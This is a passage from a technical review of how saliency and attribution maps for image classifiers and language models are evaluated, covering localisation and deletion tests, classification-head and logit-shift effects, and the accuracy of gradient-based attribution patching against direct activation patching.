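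The pointing game scores only the location of a map's maximum, so two maps that share a maximum get the same result even if they disagree everywhere else. It also assumes that the network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. *Poly-CAM* gives a counterexample in its appendix, where a classifier trained to find abnormalities in bone X-rays seemed to rely on the plaster cast. If so, a faithful map of that classifier would highlight the cast instead of the fracture and fail a localisation test.

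### Removing and restoring pixels

Insertion and deletion tests evaluate a saliency map without using the object's location. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of their saliency scores, highest first, and records how fast the class probability falls. In the insertion test, it starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

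*Poly-CAM* reports insertion and deletion scores for maps from five depths, using 2,000 ImageNet images. Its single-layer maps use one weight per channel, as Grad-CAM does, but the weights come from masking the image and rerunning the network. Noisy gradients therefore cannot explain any decline at earlier layers. The combined maps start at the last layer and add detail from earlier ones. The table shows insertion minus deletion for the version that finds its weights by both hiding and revealing pixels.

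| Depth of the map | VGG16, single layer | VGG16, combined | ResNet50, single layer | ResNet50, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth stage (last) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| First | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

In VGG16, the single-layer maps get steadily worse towards the input, which supports the view that class-insensitive early channels are a problem even without gradients. In ResNet50, by contrast, the best single-layer map comes from the fourth stage and performs as well as the best combined map, so the usual choice of the last layer was a poor one for this network and measure.

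Layer-by-layer results also depend on whether the maps are scored by insertion or deletion. For single-layer maps on VGG16, insertion was best at the last layer (0.60), but deletion was best at the third and fourth stages (0.14). The two scores disagree more when different methods are compared. On VGG16, integrated gradients at the input had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.10 against 0.18) but a much worse insertion score (0.41 against 0.58). *Poly-CAM* explains that gradients find pixels whose removal damages the prediction, but these scattered pixels alone are not enough to produce it.

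A good deletion score is evidence that the network's output is sensitive to the marked pixels, which a localisation score cannot show. But the output may also drop because partly erased photographs look unlike the training data. *Poly-CAM* uses a blurred image as the background to reduce this effect, but reports that this does not remove it. Redundancy causes the opposite error. Removing one of two interchangeable regions does not change the output, so a map that correctly ranks that region first looks wrong.

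These tests have a further problem with hidden layers because they change pixels, which alters the scored hidden units only indirectly. They also rely on the enlarged map, so a correct hidden-layer map can score badly if its positions do not line up with the pixels that affect them, as happened with HiResCAM in the masked classifier.

### Noise from later downsampling

Maps from intermediate layers often have a checkerboard pattern. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) trace it to later convolutions with a stride of 2, which halve the resolution by moving their filter two pixels at a time. Different pixels then meet different weights of the filter. Suppose the filter is

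$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the output is the sum of everything it computes. In every 2×2 block, three pixels meet a weight of 1 and the fourth meets −1, so the gradient repeats 1, 1, 1, −1 across the whole layer, whatever the image shows.

Herdt and colleagues tested three remedies, and in all three they left the first downsampling layer unchanged because it comes before the layers they wanted to map. The simplest remedy changes only the backward pass, shifting the gradient by one pixel in each direction and averaging the four copies, which turns the pattern above into 0.5 everywhere. The second changes the forward pass to match, by running each downsampling layer on four shifted inputs and averaging the results. The third replaces each downsampling layer with a small trained substitute that blends neighbouring pixels when it reduces the resolution.

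| Remedy | Reduction in gradient noise | ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.3%) | Change in insertion score | Change in deletion score (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained substitute | 12.6% | 73.1% | +2.1% | +11.8% |
| Changed backward pass | 19.5% | 73.3% (same network) | +0.8% | +16.2% |
| Changed forward pass | 21.8% | 53.3% | −7.0% | +44.2% |

The noise measure is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring scores. The figures are averages over four networks. The insertion and deletion changes are for DeepLIFT maps of the ImageNet networks.

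All three remedies made deletion worse. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on some pixels more than their neighbours because of how it downsamples. The small example supports this suggestion. Increasing the fourth pixel lowers the output, and its true derivative is −1, so the smoothed value of 0.5 has the wrong sign. The checkerboard is hard to read, but it correctly describes how small changes to that layer affect the output. Smoothing it shows more clearly which area matters, but makes the values for individual units less accurate.

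The trained substitute's maps also explain the substitute rather than the original network. The two networks can have the same accuracy and still rely on different hidden units, as the example of two heads with equal outputs showed.

The experiments still reasonably support looking beyond the two usual layers. Across four networks and two scores, a hidden layer beat the input in six of eight comparisons. On ResNet50, DeepLIFT's best insertion score was 0.706, in the third stage of the substitute network, compared with 0.684 for Grad-CAM. Its best deletion score was 0.044, in the first stage of the original network, compared with 0.147 for Grad-CAM. These are the best results from many layers, so a user who picks a layer in advance should expect worse results.

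The extra detail can be useful, as in a model that outlines tumours in tissue images. The map at the last layer of the model's encoder highlighted the whole tumour, which the output already showed, while the map at an early hidden layer of the substitute network highlighted individual cell nuclei.

### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and use attention to pass information between tokens. Many add a class token, which collects information from the patches and feeds the classification head.

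For vision transformers, there is no settled choice of layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published adaptations, lists patch tokens, attention matrices, attention outputs and several other internal quantities that a map could be computed from, each of which gives the heat map a different mathematical meaning. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a normalisation layer in the last block, which is common practice.

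Whether the patch tokens have any gradient can depend on the exact position within that block. If the head reads only the class token, the gradient of the output with respect to every patch token is zero after the last attention step, because no later operation moves information from the patches to the class token. A map of the patches therefore has to be computed before that step. If Grad-CAM is applied after it and includes the class token when averaging gradients, it can weight the patches using a gradient that comes entirely from the class token. This would repeat the DiFull error of assigning scores to positions that can no longer affect the output.

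Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several kinds of transformer. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably hold on the other networks. Class activation maps such as Grad-CAM had the best localisation scores on most of the networks when the target was a box around the object, but did poorly on transformers with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention. When Nishankar and colleagues used the object's exact outline as the target, they found that much of the advantage came from the box measure being too easy. They took class activation maps only from the final block, so the benchmark does not show how localisation changes with depth.

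*What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) compares explanation methods by removing the 196 patches of each image one at a time. It includes a new method, BiCAM, that shows negative as well as positive evidence. Each method's score is the gap between the results of removing the least important patches first and removing the most important first. On ImageNet, the gap was 0.382 for BiCAM, 0.369 for AGCAM, an earlier class activation method for transformers, and 0.340 for LRP. AGCAM was slightly better at identifying the most important patches, so BiCAM's lead came from its ranking of the unimportant ones.

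Some of the measures may not work on these models. Faithfulness correlation measures how closely the drop in output after removing random groups of pixels matches each group's total score. Nishankar and colleagues found that it barely distinguished between methods. *HiLRP* (2026), which tested 14 methods on 10 architectures, found that faithfulness correlation gave results indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method where it could be calculated. The benchmark also found no existing method that was reliable across all vision transformer families.

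## One frozen representation, different classification heads

An experimenter can measure how much the later layers alone influence a map by freezing the earlier layers, training different heads on the same representation and comparing the resulting maps. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind in *How to Probe*. They found that how the head was trained affected the maps much more than how the layers before it were trained, even though the head holds under 10% of a model's parameters.

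### Training only the head

Gairola and colleagues started from image networks that had already learned a representation, known as backbones. MoCov2, BYOL and DINO had learned from images without labels, and CLIP from images paired with captions. Other backbones had learned from labelled images in the usual way. For each one, they froze the weights and trained a linear head to predict ImageNet classes, once with cross-entropy and once with binary cross-entropy. If $y_m$ is the logit of class $m$, $c$ is the correct class and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the two losses are

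$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_m e^{y_m}}, \qquad L_{\text{BCE}} = -\log\sigma(y_c) - \sum_{m\neq c}\log\big(1-\sigma(y_m)\big)$$

Cross-entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no decision, so the correct class needs a high logit and every other class needs a low one.

They compared methods including relevance propagation, input×gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Besides conventional networks, they tested B-cos networks, whose layers are designed to make their computations easier to explain. Their main measure was the grid pointing game, the share of positive scores that fall on the correct photograph in a 3×3 grid. A uniform map scores 11.1%. They also measured how much of a map fell inside boxes around objects, how compact it was, and how the prediction changed as they deleted pixels.

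With relevance propagation, binary cross-entropy improved localisation on every self-supervised backbone and on CLIP:

| Backbone | Head trained with cross-entropy | Head trained with binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | 52% | 92% |

However, Input×gradient and Grad-CAM showed no consistent gain on conventional networks with these backbones, though both improved on backbones trained on labelled images. The effect of the loss therefore depends on the method and the backbone, and the large gains for relevance propagation do not reliably predict the gains for Grad-CAM.

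The choice of head also matters for studies that rank saliency methods. *DAVE* (2026), which proposes a method for vision transformers, computes all its DINO maps for a single linear head trained with cross-entropy. The comparison is fair for that classifier because every method explains it. But changing the training loss can improve one method's score by 40 percentage points and leave another's unchanged, so a different head might produce a different ranking.

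### From hidden units to pixels

These maps lie on the input image, although the heads differ only in how they use the hidden representation. For a linear head, the connection between the two is simple. Let $h_j(x)$ be the activation of unit $j$ in the frozen representation of image $x$, and $w_{cj}$ its weight into class $c$. Then

$$y_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,h_j(x) + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x} = \sum_j w_{cj}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x}$$

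Each derivative $\partial h_j/\partial x$ is the gradient map of one hidden unit, and it depends only on the frozen layers. The map for a class is a sum of these unit maps, with weights set by the head. Two heads on the same backbone therefore combine the same unit maps with different weights.

Input×gradient and integrated gradients also give a sum of per-unit maps weighted by the head, because multiplying by the pixel values and adding up gradients along a path both preserve the sum. In relevance propagation, each unit starts with its contribution to the logit, $w_{cj}h_j$, which the frozen layers then spread over the pixels in the same way for every head. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer adds up activation channels instead of unit gradients, again with weights from the head. The map is no longer a weighted sum after a method drops negative values or takes absolute values.

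For the grid test, Gairola and colleagues applied the head as a 1×1 convolution at every position of the backbone's final grid. This doesn't change the classifier, because a linear head gives the same logits whether the network averages the positions before or after it.

### Shifting every logit at once

Cross-entropy leaves part of a linear head undetermined. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels:

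$$\frac{e^{y_c+g(x)}}{\sum_m e^{y_m+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{y_c}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_m e^{y_m}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_m e^{y_m}}$$

The loss doesn't change either, but the gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g$. The simplest way to produce such a shift in a linear head is to add the same vector $v$ to the weights of every class, which changes each logit by $\sum_j v_jh_j$.

Suppose the hidden activations are (2, 1) and the two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Adding (0, 3) to both gives a second head:

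| | Original head | Shifted head |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the first class | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Weights of the second class | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Logits | 2 and 1 | 5 and 4 |
| Softmax probabilities | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.73 and 0.27 |
| Contributions to the first class | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Cross-entropy, first class correct | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Binary cross-entropy, first class correct | 1.44 | 4.02 |

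The second unit contributes nothing to the first class in the original head, but it contributes more than the first unit does in the shifted head. The two heads still give the same probabilities for every possible input. Heads A and B in the earlier toy case also ranked their units differently, but they would respond differently to other activations.

Gairola and colleagues built two equivalent heads on a real backbone. The two classifiers made identical predictions, but the maps for one scored 65.7% on localisation and the maps for the other scored 11.9%, barely above a uniform map. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own.

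That conclusion is too strong if the question is about the logit itself. Setting the second unit to zero lowers the first class's logit from 5 to 2 in the shifted head and leaves it at 2 in the original, as both maps correctly predict. But the probability of the first class rises from 0.73 to 0.88 in both heads, because the second unit contributed more to the rival class's logit. Reading the score of 3 as a reason for the classifier's decision therefore gets the direction of the effect wrong.

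This freedom is limited because a linear head must apply the same $v$ to every class and every image. A shift therefore adds one common map to all the class maps and cannot change the differences between them. Training also constrains the shift. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the class's probability minus its target. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent does not change the average of the class weights. If the head starts near zero, the logits for any image will average about zero after training, and some classes that are absent from the image will have positive logits.

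Binary cross-entropy pushes those positive logits below zero, which could explain the better localisation. A photograph of a different class in the grid may add positive evidence under cross-entropy and negative evidence under binary cross-entropy, and the grid pointing game ignores negative scores. But Grad-CAM should then improve too, and it did not improve consistently, so this is at best part of the explanation. Noise in the input×gradient maps may hide the benefit for that method.

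### Explaining one class against another

Subtracting one class's map from another's cancels any shift. In the example, the original head gives (2, 0) − (0, 1) = (2, −1), and the shifted head gives (2, 3) − (0, 4), which is also (2, −1). The negative score correctly shows that the second unit favours the second class.

The idea predates the work on shifts. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, noticed the same near-identical relevance maps for different classes as Sixt and colleagues, and made them class-specific by subtracting a second map that stood for all the other classes. Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways of choosing what to subtract. Taking the average over the other classes gives an implausible class as much weight as a close rival. Subtracting only the strongest rival ignores the rest.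 They propose weighting each rival $s$ by its share of the remaining probability, which for a map $\phi$ and a target class $t$ gives

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}$$

For gradient maps, this weighted contrast doesn't require a separate map for each class. The gradient of the probability $p_t$ is the contrast multiplied by $p_t(1-p_t)$, so a backward pass from the probability instead of the logit gives the contrast map up to scale.

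Logit maps and probability maps differ greatly when two classes compete. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with a VGG-16 network trained to recognise 200 species of bird, using images for which the second-ranked species had a probability above 10%. The logit maps for the two leading species were similar apart from their intensity, while the probability maps were almost complementary. Eriksson and colleagues then kept only the regions with positive scores for the second species and blurred the rest. Before blurring, that species held 28.8% of the two species' combined probability. With Grad-CAM, its share rose to 46.1% for logit maps and 75.9% for probability maps. With gradient×activation, it rose to 56.0% and 73.8%. The test should favour probability maps because it measures the contrast they describe,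 but it does confirm that logit maps often highlight evidence the two classes share.

Contrasts therefore remove the ambiguity caused by shifts, but they also remove shared evidence that a user may want to see, such as the features that show the photograph contains a bird at all. The result also depends on which rival classes the contrast includes. Probability gradients shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain, so Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for methods such as Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path. Contrasts do not always localise better. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), explaining logits gave better localisation for both gradient and path methods.

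The choice of training loss still matters when contrasts are used. A head trained with binary cross-entropy usually differs from one trained with cross-entropy by more than a shift shared by all logits. The two heads assign different probabilities, so their contrasts can also differ. For the binary head, a single logit is also meaningful on its own, because adding 3 to every logit would change every probability.

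### Deeper heads

A linear head gives each hidden unit the same weight in every image, so it cannot make a unit that responds to fur count towards "cat" only when another unit responds to whiskers. A head with its own hidden layer can do this. Its gradient map is still a weighted sum of the unit maps, but the weights are the derivatives $\partial y_c/\partial h_j$, which change from image to image.

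Gairola and colleagues replaced the linear heads with small networks of two or three layers. They found that these extracted more class-specific features from the same frozen representations, which made the maps more specific to the chosen class. This is further evidence that the head can cause a diffuse map even when the representation holds enough information to separate the classes.

A saliency map computed through a deeper head is weaker evidence about what the original model had computed. The blog post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues that the more expressive a probe is, the less a positive result reveals about the model and the more about the probe. A three-layer head may compute a distinction that no single unit in the representation carries, and the map then shows which pixels influence that new computation. Deeper heads also bring back the errors that ReLUs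 and saturation can cause in gradient maps.

### Maps from separate training runs

Retraining a network from scratch also changes its saliency maps, but for reasons that don't apply when the backbone is frozen. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of each network from different random starting weights and compared their maps for the same images. The 30 ResNet18 networks had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1% on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

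Woerl and colleagues divided the size of the average map by the size of the variation around it. A ratio below 1 means that the maps vary more between runs than they have in common. These are the ratios on Imagenette:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
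| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

Grad-CAM was most stable at the top layer, and moving it to an intermediate layer cut the ratio by roughly half or more. Even at the top layer, some pairs of networks gave maps that a viewer could interpret differently. In smaller networks, adding layers or non-linear steps made the maps less stable, while adding channels made them more stable.

Random starting weights caused only part of the difference between the maps. When all the copies began with the same weights and differed only in the random choices made during training, the ratio for input gradients rose from 0.69 to 0.83, but the maps still highlighted different places.

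None of this shows that any one map is unfaithful. The whole network changes between runs, so two equally accurate classifiers may rely on different parts of a dog, and Woerl and colleagues suspect that this accounts for some of the variation. Because they explained logits, some could also come from shifts that don't change the probabilities. Explaining differences between class logits would have tested this. They are concerned with researchers who use a classifier to learn about the data, for example to find which features of a tissue sample predict the course of a disease. For that purpose they recommend averaging the maps of many networks, and estimate that 30 networks raise the ratio about 5.5-fold. The average gives little information about any particular network, so it would not help someone checking a single deployed model.

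### Does better localisation mean a more faithful map?

With a frozen backbone and the same images, the representation stays constant, so it can't explain a change in the saliency map when only the head changes. Replacing a cross-entropy head can therefore improve the map without improving the backbone, and a poor map from that head is not evidence that DINO or CLIP failed to separate the objects in an image.

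The design does not show which of the two maps is more faithful, because each explains a different classifier. A head trained with binary cross-entropy may rely less on the other photographs in a grid. If so, 52% could accurately describe a classifier that uses evidence from other cells, and 92% one that mostly does not. The two equivalent heads make the same predictions, but their localisation scores still differ by 54 points, so the score can change without any change in the decisions it is supposed to help explain.

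Deletion tests come closer than localisation to measuring faithfulness, but in the experiments of Gairola and colleagues, deletion results improved less reliably than localisation when binary cross-entropy replaced cross-entropy. If a deletion test measures the drop in a logit, a shift in the logits can change its result, just as it can change the maps. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

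Even then, a better score may not mean that a map describes the model more accurately. Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of an 18-layer ResNet on small photographs, adding terms to the loss that made the gradients smoother or brought the logits closer to a model of how images in each class are distributed. They then used each version's gradients to choose pixels to remove from the input of an ordinary network, trained without those terms. The specially trained versions' gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it could lose without harm. Those maps contained no information about the ordinary network's weights, so their success must come from what the networks have in common, such as a tendency to rely on the object.

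Researchers have also deliberately altered networks to produce misleading maps while preserving their predictions. A user who needs to explain an existing classifier should therefore keep its original head, since replacing it with one trained for clearer maps would mean explaining a different classifier. Someone who has not yet trained a head can choose binary cross-entropy for its localisation, but must still test whether the highlighted units and pixels affect the new classifier's output.

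## Gradient scores compared with direct changes to hidden units

The most direct test of a hidden unit's saliency score is to change the unit, rerun the later layers and measure how the output changes. Most of this evidence comes from language models, where researchers routinely overwrite hidden activations and use gradients to predict which changes will affect the output.

### Activation patching and its cost

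Activation patching compares two inputs that differ in one chosen respect. In an example from Kramár and colleagues, the first prompt names the city Barcelona and leaves the country blank, and the second does the same for Beijing. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt and record a metric, such as the log probability of "Spain".
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt and save the activations.
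3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the Beijing run. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. Subtract the original value of the metric from the new one.

If the component's activation is $a$ in the Barcelona run and $a+\delta$ in the Beijing run, and $M$ is the metric as a function of that activation, the effect is

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

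A large fall in the metric means that the later layers used something in the component that differs between the two cities. The component can be a neuron, a whole layer or an attention head. Attention heads are units that run in parallel within an attention layer and are unrelated to classification heads.

The method's main drawback is that it requires a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Averaging over many prompt pairs multiplies the number of passes.

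### The gradient estimate

Attribution patching replaces the last two steps with a backward pass. It multiplies the gradient of the metric by the change in activation:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component at once. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all the components of Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, in 0.8 seconds per prompt on one graphics processor.

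When the replacement value is zero, $\delta$ equals $-a$, and the estimate is gradient×activation with its sign reversed. Tests of attribution patching are therefore also relevant to gradient×activation maps if we read those maps as predictions of the effects of ablation.

For the metric $M(a)=a^2$, the gradient at $a=1$ is 2. Moving the activation from 1 to 2 therefore gives an estimated change of 2, but the true change is $4-1=3$. Moving it from 1 to 0 gives an estimate of −2 and a true change of −1. The gradient underestimates the increase and overestimates the decrease because the slope of $a^2$ increases with $a$.

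Researchers often use the gradient estimates to shortlist components and then patch those components. Kramár and colleagues point out that this makes underestimates much more serious than overestimates, because researchers soon discover overestimates when they patch, but a component with too low a score never reaches the shortlist.

### Finding the components that matter

Kramár and colleagues tested such shortlists in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters by counting the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative that relied on patching alone, such as patching components in blocks or in random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

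Many of the components it missed were attention keys and queries, because of the saturated attention weights described earlier. The match between a query and a key determines how much one token draws on another, and if only one key changes, the attention weight is a sigmoid function of that match. If the match falls from 5 to −5, the weight drops from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987, but the gradient at 5 predicts a change of only −0.066.

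Other misses came from the cancellation between paths described earlier. If a component's direct effect on the output is 10 and its indirect effect, through later components, is −9, the total is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and a total of 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect, but two of the three worst misses had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have another source. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, and averaging over many pairs reduces the problem.

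They also propose a way to bound the largest effect that a shortlist may have missed. The method patches random subsets of the components left off the list and, for each one, compares the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that don't. This gives an upper bound at a chosen level of confidence, assuming that the effects of separate components roughly add up.

These experiments concern the ranking of components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) also examined the sizes of the estimates, using a small model that completes Python documentation. They scored edges, the connections through which one component feeds another, and found that the gradient estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects ($R^2=0.27$).

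The best-fit line in Syed and colleagues' comparison has a slope of 0.531, which mostly reflects scatter and does not show, as they conclude, that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. The correlation here is 0.52, so the true and estimated effects must have had almost the same spread. The effects of a few outlying edges are clearly overestimated, however. When Syed and colleagues moved one of these edges gradually from its original value to the replacement, the metric rose at first and then levelled off, so the metric's initial slope predicted too large a change.

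Even so, the estimates recovered circuits well. A circuit is the set of components and edges that a model uses for a task, and earlier researchers had worked out circuits for three tasks by hand. The first task was to complete Python documentation. The second, indirect object identification (IOI), was to supply the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The third, a greater-than task, was to give a war an end year later than its start year. Keeping the edges with the largest gradient scores recovered these circuits better overall than ACDC, an automated search that patches edges, although ACDC did better on one task.

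The weak correlation is compatible with the good recovery because recovering a circuit only requires its edges to score higher than the rest. In the IOI task, only six edges outside the circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The circuits are an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, because people found them by hand and may have made mistakes. Running ACDC on the edges selected by gradient score gave better results than using the gradient scores alone, which supports using them as a first filter.

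The choice of metric can make the filter useless. ACDC originally used the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. Before any patching, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero. Attribution patching then gives every component a score of zero, even if patching that component would change the output.

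### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the errors on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For each combination, they took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of their gradient estimates, and divided by the range of the true effects. This top-5 relative error ran from 7% to 69%. For nine of the combinations, they also counted how many of the five most important attention heads were in the top five by gradient estimate.

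| Task | Top-5 relative error | Share of the true top five heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 15–22% (five models) | 78–88% (four models) |
| Greater-than | 7–44% (four models) | 70–74% (two models) |
| Completing a fact | 42–69% (five models) | 31–47% (three models) |

On factual prompts, the five heads with the highest gradient scores usually included fewer than half of the heads that mattered most. The scores were no more accurate for larger models. The error on these prompts was 52% for Gemma 2 2B and 61% for Gemma 2 9B.

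The differences between tasks partly reflect how the second prompt was made. For indirect object identification, it swapped one name for another, while for the other tasks it replaced one token with a random one. The cause of the largest errors is also somewhat uncertain. Adding up gradients at ten steps between the two activations should come close to the exact effect, but in Pythia-410M it only reduced the error on factual prompts from 69% to 64%. Curvature therefore cannot account for most of that error unless the output changes very abruptly between those steps.

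Errors also vary with the kind of component. The median error over all attention heads was 4% to 7% in four models. This suggests that the gradient is much more accurate for a typical head than for the few important ones, although the two measures use different denominators. In Pythia-410M, the median was 45% for the residual stream, the running total that skip connections carry from block to block. Kramár and colleagues had warned that gradients might do worse on such large components, because replacing more of the network's state allows more non-linear effects.

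### The second-order error and a reliability score

A gradient treats the metric as a straight line. Zhang and Wang estimate the error by adding the next term of the Taylor series, which describes how the line bends:

$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ stands for everything beyond the second order. Subtracting $M(a)$ and the gradient estimate from both sides leaves the error:

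$$E = \Delta-\hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)|\le \tfrac16 L_3\|\delta\|^3$$

The constant $L_3$ limits how quickly the second derivatives change on the way from $a$ to $a+\delta$. For small changes the last term shrinks fastest, so the second-order term dominates. Dividing its size by that of the estimate gives the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

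The second derivative of $a^2$ is 2 everywhere, so moving from 1 to 2 gives a second-order term of 1. This is exactly the amount missing from the estimate of 2, and the reliability score is 0.5. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0.5 means the error is probably about half the size of the estimate. Here it is exactly half, because $a^2$ has no terms above second order. For $a^3$, the same move gives an estimate of 3, while the true change is 7. The second-order term is 3, so the score is 1, but the error is 4, or 1.33 times the estimate.

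Computing the score takes one more backward pass, which differentiates the gradient in the direction of $\delta$. It doesn't require patching. Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. The area under the ROC curve for distinguishing errors above 50% from smaller ones was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

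With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, compared with about 3% of unflagged ones. A low score therefore indicates a sound estimate much more reliably than a high score indicates a bad one. In a further test on several models, the area under the curve was above 0.97 when Zhang and Wang excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest changes in activation or the quarter with the smallest true effects.

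One of the reliability score's successes was on an attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words. The head had the seventh-largest true effect in the IOI task, but its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small, which ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32.

Saturation is a harder case because the score uses derivatives only at the starting point. For the attention weight that falls from 0.993 to 0.007, the score is 4.9, which is high enough to flag the estimate as unreliable, although the true error is about 14 times the estimate. For a unit beyond a hard limit, such as $\min(1,h)$ at $h=2$, the first and second derivatives are both zero, so the score is undefined. Zhang and Wang flag every component with an estimate of zero, which catches these units but also all those that really have no effect.

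### Whether the error comes from the component or from later layers

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the later part of the network responds, rather than to the component's own activation function. In their tests on neurons from three model families, the second derivative of the whole network's output was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's second derivative alone produced errors above 750%.

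This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. Let $z$ be a neuron's total input, $f$ its activation function and $h=f(z)$ its activation. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{dM}{dh}\,f''(z) + \frac{d^2M}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from the curvature of the later layers. But Zhang and Wang compare the total with $f''(z)$, leaving out $dM/dh$, which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the output. A large ratio or a low correlation may only mean that $dM/dh$ varies from neuron to neuron.

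Their own measurements suggest the opposite for neurons. Patching a neuron just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect, because the later layers receive the same value. The gradient estimates differ only in whether they pass through that function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% before the function and 4% after it, so most of the error for these neurons came from taking the gradient through the function. Kramár and colleagues chose to score neurons after the activation function for this reason. An attention head's output goes straight into the later network without an activation function of its own, so all of its error must arise there.

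For a hidden-layer map, the choice to score units before or after their activation function can therefore matter more than anything in the later layers.

### Agreement in other models

Gradient scores that closely match the effects of direct changes in one model may not do so in another. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing a noun with a synonym or "left" with "right". Then they put the original activations back into the attention output of one layer at a time and measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration. The correlation between gradient estimates and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from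 zero.

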